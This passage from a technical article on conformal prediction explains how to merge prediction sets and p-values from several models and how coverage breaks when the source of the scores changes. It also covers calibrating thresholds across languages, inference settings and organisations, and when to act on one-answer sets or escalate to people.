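1 − 2(w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + … + w_Kα_K).

This bound holds even if the user doesn't know the actual miss rates, so it also applies when a supplier falls short of its stated coverage. The user must choose the weights before seeing the sets. With only three sets, the weights often make no difference. If all are below 1/2, any two sets outvote the third, as they would with equal weights, and if one is above 1/2, the merged set is just the set with that weight.

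Gasparin and Ramdas also replace the fixed cut-off of 1/2 with a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The user keeps an option when the share of sets containing it exceeds U, so the chance of losing the true answer equals the share of sets that miss it. On average, that share is at most α, so coverage is again at least 1 − α. With three sets, an option stays with probability 1/3 if one set contains it, 2/3 if two do, and 1 if all three do.

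If the cut-off is 1/2 + U/2 instead, with U drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the merged set is never larger than the ordinary majority vote and still has coverage of at least 1 − 2α. The ordinary vote's coverage is often well above this guarantee, and the smaller sets lose some of that excess. For three independent 90% sets, coverage falls from 97.2% to 81%. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend randomisation for automated systems, but not where a person could rerun the procedure until it gives a convenient answer.

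A different improvement applies when the sets are exchangeable, for example when one supplier repeats the same method on several random splits of its data. The user takes the majority vote of the first set, then of the first two, and so on, and keeps only the options that are in the majority every time. The coverage guarantee is still 1 − 2α, and the resulting set is never larger than the one from an ordinary majority vote. The guarantee also holds if the user keeps adding sets and stops once the result seems stable.

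Sets from different companies are not normally exchangeable, but putting them in a random order makes them exchangeable. With three sets, this method simply intersects two chosen at random, because any option in both already has a majority of the three. Gasparin and Ramdas tested the method by merging 20 intervals with a 95% target, each from a regression model with a different setting. The ordinary vote covered 97% of outcomes, the random-order vote 93%, the vote with cut-off U 96%, and the vote with cut-off 1/2 + U/2 92%.

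### Merging p-values

A supplier can send the conformal p-value of each candidate, which gives the user more information than a prediction set without revealing the model's probabilities. For the true answer, a valid p-value is at or below any number t with probability at most t. P-values from different models all have this property, even if the models' scores are on different scales, so a user can combine each candidate's p-values into one and keep the candidates whose combined p-value exceeds α.

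Multiplying the smallest of K p-values by K gives a valid result, by the same addition of miss rates as for the intersection. For three p-values, 1.5 times the median is also valid and corresponds to the majority vote. Twice the average is valid for any number of p-values, however they depend on one another. To see why, define

f(p) = max(0, 2 − 2p/α).

1. For the true answer, the average of f(p) is at most α. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is the area of a triangle with base α and height 2. Any other valid p-value is small no more often, so its average is no higher.
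2. The function f is convex, so the average of f over the K p-values is at least f of their average. If the average p-value is at or below α/2, f of that average is at least 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, the average of f reaches 1 with probability at most α. Twice the average p-value is therefore at or below α with probability at most α.

The factor of two is necessary. Suppose one p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the other equals 0.1 minus the first when the first is below 0.1 and equals the first otherwise. Both p-values are valid, but their average is exactly 0.05 in 10% of cases, whereas a valid p-value is 0.05 or less in at most 5% of cases.

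The three rules can disagree about the same candidate, as these invented p-values show for α = 0.1.

| p-values | 3 × smallest | 1.5 × median | 2 × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.04, 0.60 | 0.12, keep | 0.06, drop | 0.45, keep |
| 0.01, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.03, drop | 0.30, keep | 0.34, keep |
| 0.035, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.105, keep | 0.06, drop | 0.083, drop |

One very small p-value is enough to drop a candidate under the first rule, while the median requires two. The user has to choose the rule before seeing the p-values, because trying all three and keeping the smallest set would lose the guarantee.

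Merging p-values can give much smaller sets than voting. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, merged results from several observations of the same item, such as photographs of one plant. On simulated data with ten classes and a 90% target, the sets averaged 6.6 classes with a single observation and 3.6 after merging the p-values of 20 observations. Majority voting was overly cautious and gave larger sets than merging p-values. However, all the p-values came from one classifier and one calibration set, and Fermanian and colleagues used their exact joint distribution to set the threshold. That distribution is not available for different models with unknown dependence, so the gain there could be smaller.

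### Choosing the smallest set

Keeping only the smallest set for each case can push coverage below the target even when every supplier meets it, since a set may be small because it leaves out the true answer. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. On each case, one of K suppliers, chosen at random, returns an empty set and the others return every possible answer. With ten suppliers, each has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so its coverage is zero.

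Choosing the smallest of several prediction sets can lower coverage even when the models are independent. If three models independently return an empty set 10% of the time and every possible answer otherwise, each covers the truth 90% of the time, but the smallest set covers it only 72.9% of the time. With or without independence, if each of K models misses with probability at most α, the smallest set has coverage of at least 1 − Kα, as the intersection does, because it can miss only if at least one model's set misses.

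The user can restore the target by asking each supplier for a miss rate of α/K. For a 90% target, this means 96.7% coverage from each of three suppliers, or 99% from each of ten. The sets grow, and each supplier needs more calibration data. To get a finite threshold, each supplier needs at least 29 examples when there are three suppliers and 99 when there are ten.

A less strict correction lets the user favour small sets, but only up to a limit. With four suppliers, for example, the user could pick at random between the two smallest sets. Each set then has at most a 1/2 chance of selection, so the miss rate is at most half the sum of the four miss rates, or 2α. Hegazy and colleagues develop this idea into a method that minimises the expected set size for a chosen limit.

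Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, study a milder form of selection. They choose one model for all cases, the one with the smallest sets overall, and use the same n calibration examples for the choice and the thresholds. For independent examples, they prove that coverage is at least

(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − (√(log(2K)/2) + 1/3) / √n.

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, this bound guarantees 86.0% coverage for three models and 84.7% for twenty. The number of models matters much less than in 1 − Kα because every case uses the same model, and large calibration samples limit how much chance can affect which model is chosen. The bound is also conservative. In the previous section's example, choosing between two independent sources lowered coverage by only 0.5 percentage points with 999 examples.

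Running the procedure with a smaller α can make up for the lost coverage. With three models and 1,000 examples, an α of about 0.06 guarantees 90% coverage. With 100 examples, the correction exceeds the permitted miss rate of 10%, so the procedure can guarantee 90% coverage only by including every possible answer in the set. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, found that this correction often produced extremely wide intervals.

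Yang and Kuchibhotla restore the full guarantee by splitting the data once more. They train the models on one part, choose among them on a second, and recompute the chosen model's threshold on a third. This leaves a smaller sample for both the choice and the threshold. Liang and colleagues avoid the extra split by including the new case in the selection, treating it the same way as the calibration cases, and repeating the selection for each candidate answer.

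Splitting the data further also works when the choice of model varies from case to case, if the user can see the scores. Hegazy and colleagues use separate data to fix a rule that picks a model for each case. They then apply the rule to every calibration case, find the rank of the true answer's score under the chosen model, and set the threshold from these ranks. In regression experiments on three real datasets and one simulated dataset, with a 90% coverage target, this method gave the shortest average intervals of those they compared.

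### Pooling first or merging afterwards

The choice between pooling and merging depends first on what the suppliers will share.

| | Pool probabilities first | Merge finished sets |
|---|---|---|
| What each supplier reveals | Probabilities for every calibration case and new case | One set for each new case |
| Labelled examples | One common calibration set | Each supplier's own calibration set |
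| Guarantee with α = 0.1 | At least 90% | At least 80% by majority vote, or 85% with three sets |

Merging prediction sets doesn't require a common calibration set, but each supplier's calibration examples must resemble the new cases. Pooling requires treating calibration cases and new ones the same way. Fermanian and colleagues warn that calibrating a classifier on single photographs and then averaging its probabilities over several breaks exchangeability and gives excessively large sets.

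Pooling the models' forecasts before forming a set can give smaller sets than merging finished ones, because a finished set doesn't record how strongly its model favours each option. In the earlier example with two random bits, merging the two forecasters' sets by any rule always gives two answers, while pooling first gives an average of 1.5.

Merging separately calibrated sets can be better than pooling the models when one model is badly overconfident. In the example with a good model and a random guesser, the equal-weight pool's sets averaged 1.9 answers. With separate calibration, the guesser's sets would contain all ten options. Intersecting them with the good model's sets would leave one answer per question, with 91% coverage, although the guarantee for intersecting two sets is only 80%.

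Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, build on this advantage of the intersection. They divide the permitted miss rate unequally among the models, so that α₁ + … + α_K = α, and intersect the resulting sets. If the division is fixed in advance, coverage is at least 1 − α. If it is chosen to give the smallest sets on the calibration data, the guarantee becomes approximate, but a further data split restores it. Xu and colleagues report considerably smaller sets than existing methods, but their approach needs suppliers that can produce sets at any requested level.

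Merging doesn't necessarily improve on the best single model. Gasparin and Ramdas used four models to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice measurements, with 5,000 observations to build the intervals and 875 to test them.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 95.8% | 40.1 |
| Lasso (a penalised linear model) | 96.0% | 40.2 |
| Neural network | 96.1% | 32.5 |
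| Random forest | 94.9% | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 95.1% | 29.5 |
| Vote with cut-off U | 96.1% | 32.5 |
| Vote with cut-off 1/2 + U/2 | 92.3% | 20.6 |
| Votes in random order | 91.8% | 20.7 |

The comparison doesn't include a pooled model, so it can't show whether pooling would have given narrower intervals. The majority vote's intervals were more than twice as wide as the random forest's, at almost the same coverage, because the three weaker models could outvote the random forest. A user who had identified the random forest as the best model on separate data would have done better to use it alone.

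## When the source of the scores changes or varies from case to case

Pooling and merging assume that each source stays the same between calibration and deployment. Companies often break this assumption. They compress a model to save memory, change its temperature or send some requests to a cheaper model, and then keep using the old threshold.

### Changed sources and mixed sources

If calibration uses one source and deployment uses another, the rank argument fails because the new score is not distributed like the calibration scores. Coverage can then take any value. Doula and Mühlhäuser give an extreme example in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. If the old source gives every true answer a score of 0 and the new source gives every true answer a score of 1, the threshold is 0 and coverage is zero. Coverage can instead rise if the new source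 gives true answers lower scores.

A stable mixture of sources keeps the guarantee but can hide a weak source. Suppose a router sends each request to one of two models with equal probability, during calibration and afterwards, and the user sets one threshold from all the calibration scores together. The scores are exchangeable, because the same random routing produces all of them. Average coverage is therefore at least 90%, but it could be 82% for one model and 98% for the other:

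0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 98% = 90%.

In 1,000 cases, the sets miss about 100 true answers, 90 of them in cases handled by the weaker model. Average coverage also depends on the routing. If the router later sends 80% of requests to the weaker model, coverage falls to 85.2%, even though neither model has changed.

The average guarantee is useful for an individual source only if that source handles a large enough share of the cases. As with any group of cases, coverage for a source that handles a share π of them is at least 1 − α/π. For α = 0.1, this lower bound is 80% for a source that handles half the cases and zero for one that handles a tenth.

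### An audit of inference settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured both problems on eight small language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They tested twelve combinations of two settings that leave the trained model unchanged. The numerical precision was either 16-bit or an 8-bit or 4-bit approximation that saves memory, and the temperature T was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.

The models were tested on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, DBpedia, CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and MobileActions (choosing which function a phone should run). The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models, using LAC with a 90% target, when deployment used 4-bit precision and T = 0.5.

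| Benchmark | Calibrated on the same setting | On another setting, average | On another setting, worst | On all settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

The "worst" column averages each model's lowest result. The lowest result for a single model on MMLU-Pro was 44.3%. The sets were also smaller with mismatched calibration, which could look like an improvement. On MMLU-Pro, they averaged 4.0 options, compared with 7.1 with matched calibration.

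Lowering the temperature can reduce coverage. Suppose a question has ten options, the true answer is B, and the threshold, set at T = 1, admits options with a probability of at least 0.07.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (top option) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B (true answer) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| each of the other eight | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At T = 1, the set is {A, B}. At T = 0.5, it is {A}, because the lower temperature moves probability from B to A. The models in the audit often ranked the true answer below first place on MMLU-Pro, so this probably happened on many questions.

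The effect reverses when a model is accurate enough that its threshold comes from correct top answers. Lowering T raises the probability of those answers, so a threshold set at a higher temperature is too lenient. This probably explains the results of Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia. When it was deployed at T = 0.5, its coverage averaged 94.6% with mismatched calibration and 96.4% with pooled calibration.

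The same model failed in the other direction when it was deployed at a temperature of 1 or more with the worst calibration setting. Coverage was close to zero because nearly every set was empty. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no consistent ordering of the settings, and they don't offer a theory that predicts which changes will lower coverage.

Pooled calibration on MMLU-Pro shows how a mixture can hide a weak source. At 4-bit precision, coverage averaged 90% over the four temperatures, but it was 69% at T = 0.5, so it averaged about 97% at the other three.

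The audit is less clear about the separate effects of temperature and precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either can cause a failure on its own, but their averages fix only one deployment setting at a time, while the calibration settings still vary in both temperature and precision. The models were also small, and the scores came from token probabilities, so the losses may be larger or smaller for large models or for models that write out their probabilities.

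### One threshold for 51 languages

A single model can behave like several sources if its scores depend on a feature of the case, such as the language of a request. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial interfaces that return a probability for each option of a fixed question. Its main test used 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, with 59 possible intents. A simple rule acted on the top option if its probability was at least 0.9.

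With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the rule acted on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Even when the model had classified both versions of a request correctly, the rule acted more often on the English version in all three vendors' interfaces, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues also built LAC prediction sets from gpt-6-luna's answers to another 150 requests in each language. They calibrated on half of the requests and tested on the other half, over 200 random splits. A shared threshold with a 90% target gave 91% coverage on average, but coverage fell below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages. On XNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, it fell below 90% in 7 of 15 languages.

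Setting a separate threshold for each language raised coverage, averaged over the splits, to at least 91% in all 51 languages. The table shows coverage and the share of sets with exactly one answer for four of these languages.

| Language | Shared threshold: coverage | One-answer sets | Own threshold: coverage | One-answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 53% | 91% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 27% | 95% | 7% |
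| Javanese | 86% | 22% | 96% | 5% |
| Khmer | 84% | 30% | 94% | 8% |

The repair, which used separate thresholds, made the sets much larger in some languages. The average set held 3.0 intents in English and 21.5 in the language with the largest sets. The model classified 83% of the English requests correctly but only 64% of the Javanese ones, so Javanese sets had to include many more intents to reach the same coverage. People who write in Javanese would get reliable sets, but a person would still have to handle most of their requests.

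Rounding made the difference larger. The interface reports probabilities to two decimals, and on one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. At those thresholds, a set could hold a single answer only if every other intent rounded to zero. Separate thresholds widened the gap between English and the language with the lowest share of one-answer sets from 30 to 35 points with randomised APS, and from 30 to 51 points with LAC.

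These conformal results are exploratory. Each language's threshold used only 75 requests, so realised coverage would vary by about 3 percentage points between samples. The shared threshold used 3,825 scores, but they came from 51 versions of the same 75 requests. Vangala and Navya, whose method Yao and colleagues applied, had found a similar problem using a simpler text classifier. Their shared threshold met its 90% target on average but covered only 77.5% of Somali cases, and 100 to 200 labels per language were enough to fix the shortfall.

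### Separate thresholds and the largest threshold

If the user knows which source produced each case's scores, the direct remedy is a separate threshold for each source. The user runs the calibration questions through every source, computes a threshold for each, and applies the matching threshold to each new case. The rank argument then holds within each source. Twelve settings of one model need twelve runs but only one set of labels. Covering several languages takes more work, because each language needs its own labelled requests.

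Making the sources more alike can partly avoid this problem. When Yao and colleagues translated the requests into English before classifying them, the gap at the 0.9 cut-off fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. They didn't report prediction sets for the translated requests.

If the user doesn't know which source produced a case, they can safely use the largest of the separate thresholds. It is at least as high as the threshold for the true source, so the set contains everything that threshold would have admitted. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for every source, however the sources are mixed, but the sets are larger for every source whose own threshold is lower.

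Doula and Mühlhäuser also test a two-stage method that tries to narrow down the source first.

1. Split the calibration data into two parts. On the first part, compute a threshold for each source with a miss rate of α/2.
2. For each case in the second part, count how many options each of these thresholds would admit. The list of counts gives clues about the source and doesn't require the true answer.
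3. Train a classifier to predict the source from these counts. Then use held-out cases to turn its predictions into a conformal set of plausible sources, which omits the real source with probability at most α/2.
4. For a new case, find the plausible sources and use the largest of their thresholds.

The final set misses the true answer only if the plausible sources omit the real one or if the real source's own set omits the answer. Each of these errors has probability at most α/2, so coverage is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds only on average over sources, and it requires the sources to appear in deployment in the same proportions as in the second part of the calibration data.

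The next table shows the average number of options per set at 4-bit precision, over the eight models and four temperatures.

| Benchmark | Matching threshold | Largest threshold | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBpedia | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The two-stage method gave smaller sets than using the largest threshold did on DBpedia and MobileActions, but larger ones on the other two benchmarks. Its separate thresholds have to be stricter because half of the permitted miss rate goes to identifying the source. On MMLU-Pro, both methods produced sets containing most of the options, so users have a strong reason to find out the setting if they can.

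### How much coverage a change can cost

These methods need calibration scores from every source that might be used in deployment. When a source is missing, the possible loss of coverage depends on how much its scores differ from the calibration scores, as measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

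One such event is that the true answer's score is at or below the threshold. If all cases are independent, the calibration cases come from the old source and the new case comes from the new source, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d,

where d is the distance between the two distributions of true-answer scores. With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. In the audit, the lowest coverage on MMLU-Pro was 44% instead of 90%, so the two settings' score distributions must have been at least about 0.45 apart.

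Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). Before seeing the data, the user gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that should resemble the new one. The new case has a weight of 1, and dividing by the total gives

w̃_i = w_i / (1 + w₁ + … + w_n).

The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration cases with that score or a lower one have a combined weight w̃ of at least 1 − α. If their combined weight never gets that high, the threshold is infinite. Coverage is then at least

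1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃_n d_n),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence after calibration case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are exchangeable, the swap changes nothing and every d_i is zero. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that weighting therefore does no harm to coverage when the data are exchangeable after all.

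Weights are most useful when a source drifts slowly. Suppose the user has 1,000 past cases, and d_i is 0.0005 for the most recent case and grows by 0.0005 with each step into the past. With equal weights, the maximum coverage loss under the bound is 25 percentage points. If each case's weight is instead 0.99 times that of the next more recent case, the maximum loss falls to about 5 points. However, the threshold becomes noisier, because these weights make the 1,000 cases about as informative as 200 equally weighted ones.

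The bound is hard to use as a safety check. Estimating the distances requires labelled cases from the new source, and a user who has enough of those can recalibrate instead. The bound also lowers the guaranteed coverage for every difference between the sources, including harmless ones. If the new source gives all true answers much lower scores, the distance can be close to 1 while coverage rises to 100%.

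### Weighting for a known shift in the questions

If the questions change but the source doesn't, a user may be able to restore the full guarantee by weighting the calibration data. Suppose the calibration data are 80% chemistry questions and 20% law questions, and an ordinary threshold covers 95% of the chemistry answers and 70% of the law answers. Average coverage is 90%, but it falls to 75% if deployment has 20% chemistry questions and 80% law questions.

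Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a remedy in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They weight each case by a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in calibration.

Here a chemistry question has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a law question has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold is weighted like that of Barber and colleagues, except that the new case has its own weight w(x) instead of 1. Average coverage in deployment is then at least 90%, but coverage within chemistry or law can differ from the average.

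*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two conditions for this guarantee. The relation between questions and answers must stay the same, and the calibration data must include every kind of question that can appear in deployment. If the calibration data contain no law questions, reweighting cannot correct for their absence. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for a change in how common each answer is, for example when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. This correction uses ratios of class frequencies as weights.

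Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 80 chemistry questions and 20 law questions, this gives

(80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 / 325 ≈ 31.

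The 100 examples are therefore worth about 31, and realised coverage varies more between calibration samples. A user can allow for this variation by aiming for a higher coverage level. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calculates how much higher it must be for the weighted set to meet its target in most calibration samples. The paper also warns against relying only on the largest weight. In one example, a single group is 21 times as common in deployment, while all other inputs are almost as common as before. A bound based on the largest weight would treat the whole sample as 21 times smaller.

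Users rarely know the likelihood ratio exactly. They can estimate it from unlabelled questions, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration questions from deployment questions, but errors in the estimate can lower coverage.

These weights can't correct for a changed model. In the audit of inference settings, the questions had the same distribution throughout, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the weighted threshold equals the ordinary one.

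### Calibration data in several organisations

Hospitals or companies may want a common threshold without sharing their calibration cases. Humbert and colleagues study a method in which each organisation runs the same model on its own labelled cases and sends a central server a single message containing the score at an agreed rank. The server sorts these scores and uses the one at another agreed rank as the threshold.

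For example, three hospitals could each send the 18th smallest of their 19 scores, and the server could take the median. Average coverage is then 90.7% if the cases are independent and come from one distribution and no scores tie. Humbert and colleagues give formulas for choosing which rank each hospital sends and which the server takes, and show that the method performs nearly as well as pooling all the scores in one place.

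The guarantee fails when the hospitals' patients differ. If the hospitals send 0.80, 0.93 and 0.99, the median is 0.93, which may be much too low for patients at the third hospital. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that the possible loss of coverage depends on a total variation distance, which shrinks as the hospitals' score distributions become more alike.

Weighting can help if the hospitals have different kinds of patients but symptoms relate to diagnoses in the same way at each. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (2023), each organisation fits a simple statistical model to its inputs and shares only the model's parameters, which the others use to estimate the likelihood ratios. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) criticises earlier weighted methods for ignoring the extra variation in coverage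 and for needing several rounds of messages. Its method gives each organisation a separate weighted threshold and can work with one round, but the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

### When a provider updates the model

After a provider updates a model, the old threshold no longer has a coverage guarantee, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old version needed a probability cut-off of 0.07 to reach 90% coverage. The new version is right on 88% of questions, more than before, and always gives its top option a probability of at least 0.94. No other option can reach 0.07, so every set contains only the top option, and coverage falls to 88%, below the target.

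The user should therefore recompute the threshold before relying on the new version. The old labels are still correct, so rerunning 999 calibration questions takes 999 new queries but no new labelling. Recomputing the threshold restores the guarantee only if the provider didn't train the new version on those questions, which is hard to rule out for public benchmarks.

A user also has to know when the model has changed. Yao and colleagues note that the name gpt-6-luna doesn't identify a fixed version. When they resent 7,589 requests on another day, the top option was the same for 94.5% and the decision at the 0.9 cut-off was the same for 93.8%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had updated the model, because hosted models can vary from run to run. Within one session, however, 150 repeated requests returned identical probabilities. The other two vendors' interfaces included a dated version name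 in every response, which would let a user calibrate the next version before switching to it.

Some providers may introduce an update gradually, so the old and new versions answer different requests for a while. A pooled threshold is unreliable in this period because the proportion of requests each version answers keeps changing. If the user can calibrate both versions, using the larger of the two thresholds keeps coverage at or above the target for each.

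A linear pool gives the user another temporary measure, because it limits the effect of one model's update. If three models are weighted equally and an update changes one model's probabilities by at most 0.15, the pooled probabilities change by at most 0.05. Lowering the pool's cut-off by 0.05 therefore keeps every option that the old set would have contained, so coverage stays at or above the target. However, a cut-off of 0.07 would become 0.02, which could admit most of the ten options on a hard question. The user would also need to know the 0.15 limit in advance, and running a sample of questions through both versions can only estimate it.

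## Acting on one-answer sets and escalating the rest

Even with a threshold that matches the source, the user has to turn each prediction set into an action. Wang, Xie and colleagues choose the action by the number of candidates in the set. If the set has one candidate, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person receives the case with the list. If it has none, a person reviews the case from scratch.

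### When a set has exactly one answer

With LAC, the decision depends only on the cut-off 1 − q̂ and the two highest probabilities, p₁ and p₂.

| Condition | Candidates in the set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ ≥ 1 − q̂ and p₂ < 1 − q̂ | one | act |
| p₂ ≥ 1 − q̂ | several | escalate with the list |
| p₁ < 1 − q̂ | none | full review |

The threshold also limits how many candidates a set can contain. Each candidate in the set has a probability of at least 1 − q̂, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. A set of m candidates therefore satisfies m(1 − q̂) ≤ 1, so when q̂ is below 1, it has at most 1/(1 − q̂) candidates, rounded down. When q̂ equals 1, the set contains every option.

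The earlier threshold of 0.93 limits a set to 14 options, so it has no effect on a ten-option question. On mathematics questions, Wang, Xie and colleagues' group of models had a final threshold of 0.740 for a 95% target, which allows at most three options in a set, and 0.126 for a 90% target, which allows at most one. Whenever q̂ is below 0.5, two options can't both reach the cut-off, so every escalated case has an empty set and the reviewer never gets a shortlist.

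A set can contain only one answer even when the model has low confidence in it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.07 and a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.46 and each of the other nine options 0.06. Only the top answer reaches the cut-off, so the system acts on it. On another question, the model gives its top answer 0.92 and the runner-up 0.08. Both reach the cut-off, so the system escalates the question. If these probabilities are calibrated, the system acts on an answer with a 54% chance of being wrong and escalates a question whose top answer has only an 8% chance of being wrong.

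With exact probabilities, the best rule would escalate whenever the highest probability is below a fixed level, regardless of the runner-up. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call this Chow's rule. For the company in the first section, where a wrong action costs fifty times as much as a person's check, that level is 98%. On yes-or-no questions, the LAC rule has the same form, because p₂ is 1 − p₁ and a single limit on p₁ decides whether the system acts. With more than two options, the two rules can disagree.

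Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish two reasons for escalating a yes-or-no case. A set with both answers indicates ambiguity, because neither looks unusual enough to exclude. An empty set indicates novelty, because both answers look unusual. But a lenient target also produces empty sets on ordinary cases. In Dabah and Tirer's CIFAR-10 experiments, the LAC sets averaged 0.91 classes, so at least 9% of them were empty, although the test images came from the same dataset as the calibration images. A sudden rise in the share of empty sets is more informative than the presence of some empty sets. In the audit of inference settings, nearly every set from one model was empty after a change of temperature.

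### What coverage implies about the automated answers

The coverage guarantee limits misses over all cases, while a company that automates decisions needs to know the error among acted-on cases. The two are related because every miss falls into one of three groups:

P(miss) = P(no answer) + P(wrong | one answer) · P(one answer) + P(miss | several answers) · P(several answers).

An empty set always misses, which explains the first term. If the overall miss rate is at most α, dropping the last term and rearranging gives

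P(wrong | one answer) ≤ (α − P(no answer)) / P(one answer).

The next table shows this limit for α = 0.05 and no empty sets.

| Share of cases with a one-answer set | Largest possible error among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 95% | 5.3% |

The limit is loose when one-answer sets are rare, because all the permitted misses could fall among them. In Yao and colleagues' study, separate thresholds with a 90% target gave one-answer sets to only 5% of Javanese requests. The target permits misses on 10% of requests, so the coverage guarantee doesn't rule out that every automated answer is wrong.

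Without empty sets, the limit is at least α. A company that wants at most 2% errors among automated cases while automating half of all cases would need α = 0.01, and lowering α enlarges the sets, which usually leaves fewer cases to automate. Empty sets lower the limit because each one counts as a miss but causes no automated error. If 4% of sets are empty and 90% have one answer, the limit at α = 0.05 is 1/90, or 1.1%, but a person has to review every case with an empty set.

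The actual error can be far below the limit, and a lower limit is not evidence that the automated answers are more accurate. In Mariya's test of Qwen on English medical questions with a 90% target, the limit was 33% before temperature scaling, and the actual error was 16%. Scaling left fewer one-answer sets, so the limit rose to 43%, but the actual error fell to 13%.

### Two possible answers

When there are only two possible answers, a set with both of them always contains the true one. The last term in the decomposition is then zero, and the limit becomes an equality if α is replaced by the actual miss rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove that the error among one-answer sets is exactly

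(α − P(no answer)) / P(one answer)

for a randomised version of conformal prediction that learns each true answer before it handles the next case. In that setting, the miss rate is exactly α.

In ordinary split conformal prediction, the threshold stays fixed, and an unlucky calibration sample can push the realised miss rate above α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues correct for this by building the sets with a stricter miss rate,

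α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of calibration examples and δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the realised miss rate is then at most α. The error among one-answer sets is therefore at most (α − P(no answer)) / P(one answer), where both shares refer to the sets built with α′. (The formula in their appendix has α′ in the numerator instead of α. That doesn't follow from the previous step, which only limits the miss rate to α.)

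This correction needs a lot of data. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, α′ isn't positive with fewer than 600 examples, and with 1,000 it is only 1.1%. The exact Beta distribution of realised coverage allows a miss rate of about 3.9% with the same 1,000 examples, so a user with independent cases can use a milder correction.

A user can estimate the error rate among one-answer sets without labelling the new cases. Suppose a spam filter with α = 0.05 handles 2,000 emails and produces 20 empty sets and 1,600 one-answer sets. About 100 misses are expected, and the empty sets account for 20 of them. The other 80 must be among the one-answer sets, because a two-answer set contains both possible labels. The estimated error rate is therefore 80 out of 1,600, or 5%. With more than two possible answers, the same calculation estimates only an upper limit on the error rate, because some misses can occur in larger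 sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found the estimate noisy at large α, probably because there were many empty sets and few one-answer sets.

Raising α doesn't always increase automation. As α grows, two-answer sets shrink to one answer, but some one-answer sets become empty. With a nearest-neighbour model on a dataset of 1,055 examples, the share of one-answer sets never exceeded about 40%. When two values of α give the same share, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend the smaller one because its error rate is lower.

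### Tuning for more one-answer sets

Most scores aim for small sets on average, but a reduction from five candidates to three doesn't save an escalation. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, design a score, SOCOP, that aims to minimise

P(more than one answer) + λ · (average set size),

while keeping the usual coverage guarantee. The user chooses λ, which is zero or positive. A large λ gives the same sets as LAC. With λ = 0, every set contains either the top answer alone or all the options, because a second candidate incurs the full penalty and further candidates add nothing to it.

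For each case, the method sorts the options by probability and considers the top k as a possible set. For a given number η, it chooses the k that minimises

(1 if k > 1, otherwise 0) + λk − η · (total probability of the top k).

Increasing η puts more weight on the total probability, so the set never shrinks. A candidate's score is the value of η above which it enters the set, and the standard conformal procedure then sets a threshold on these scores.

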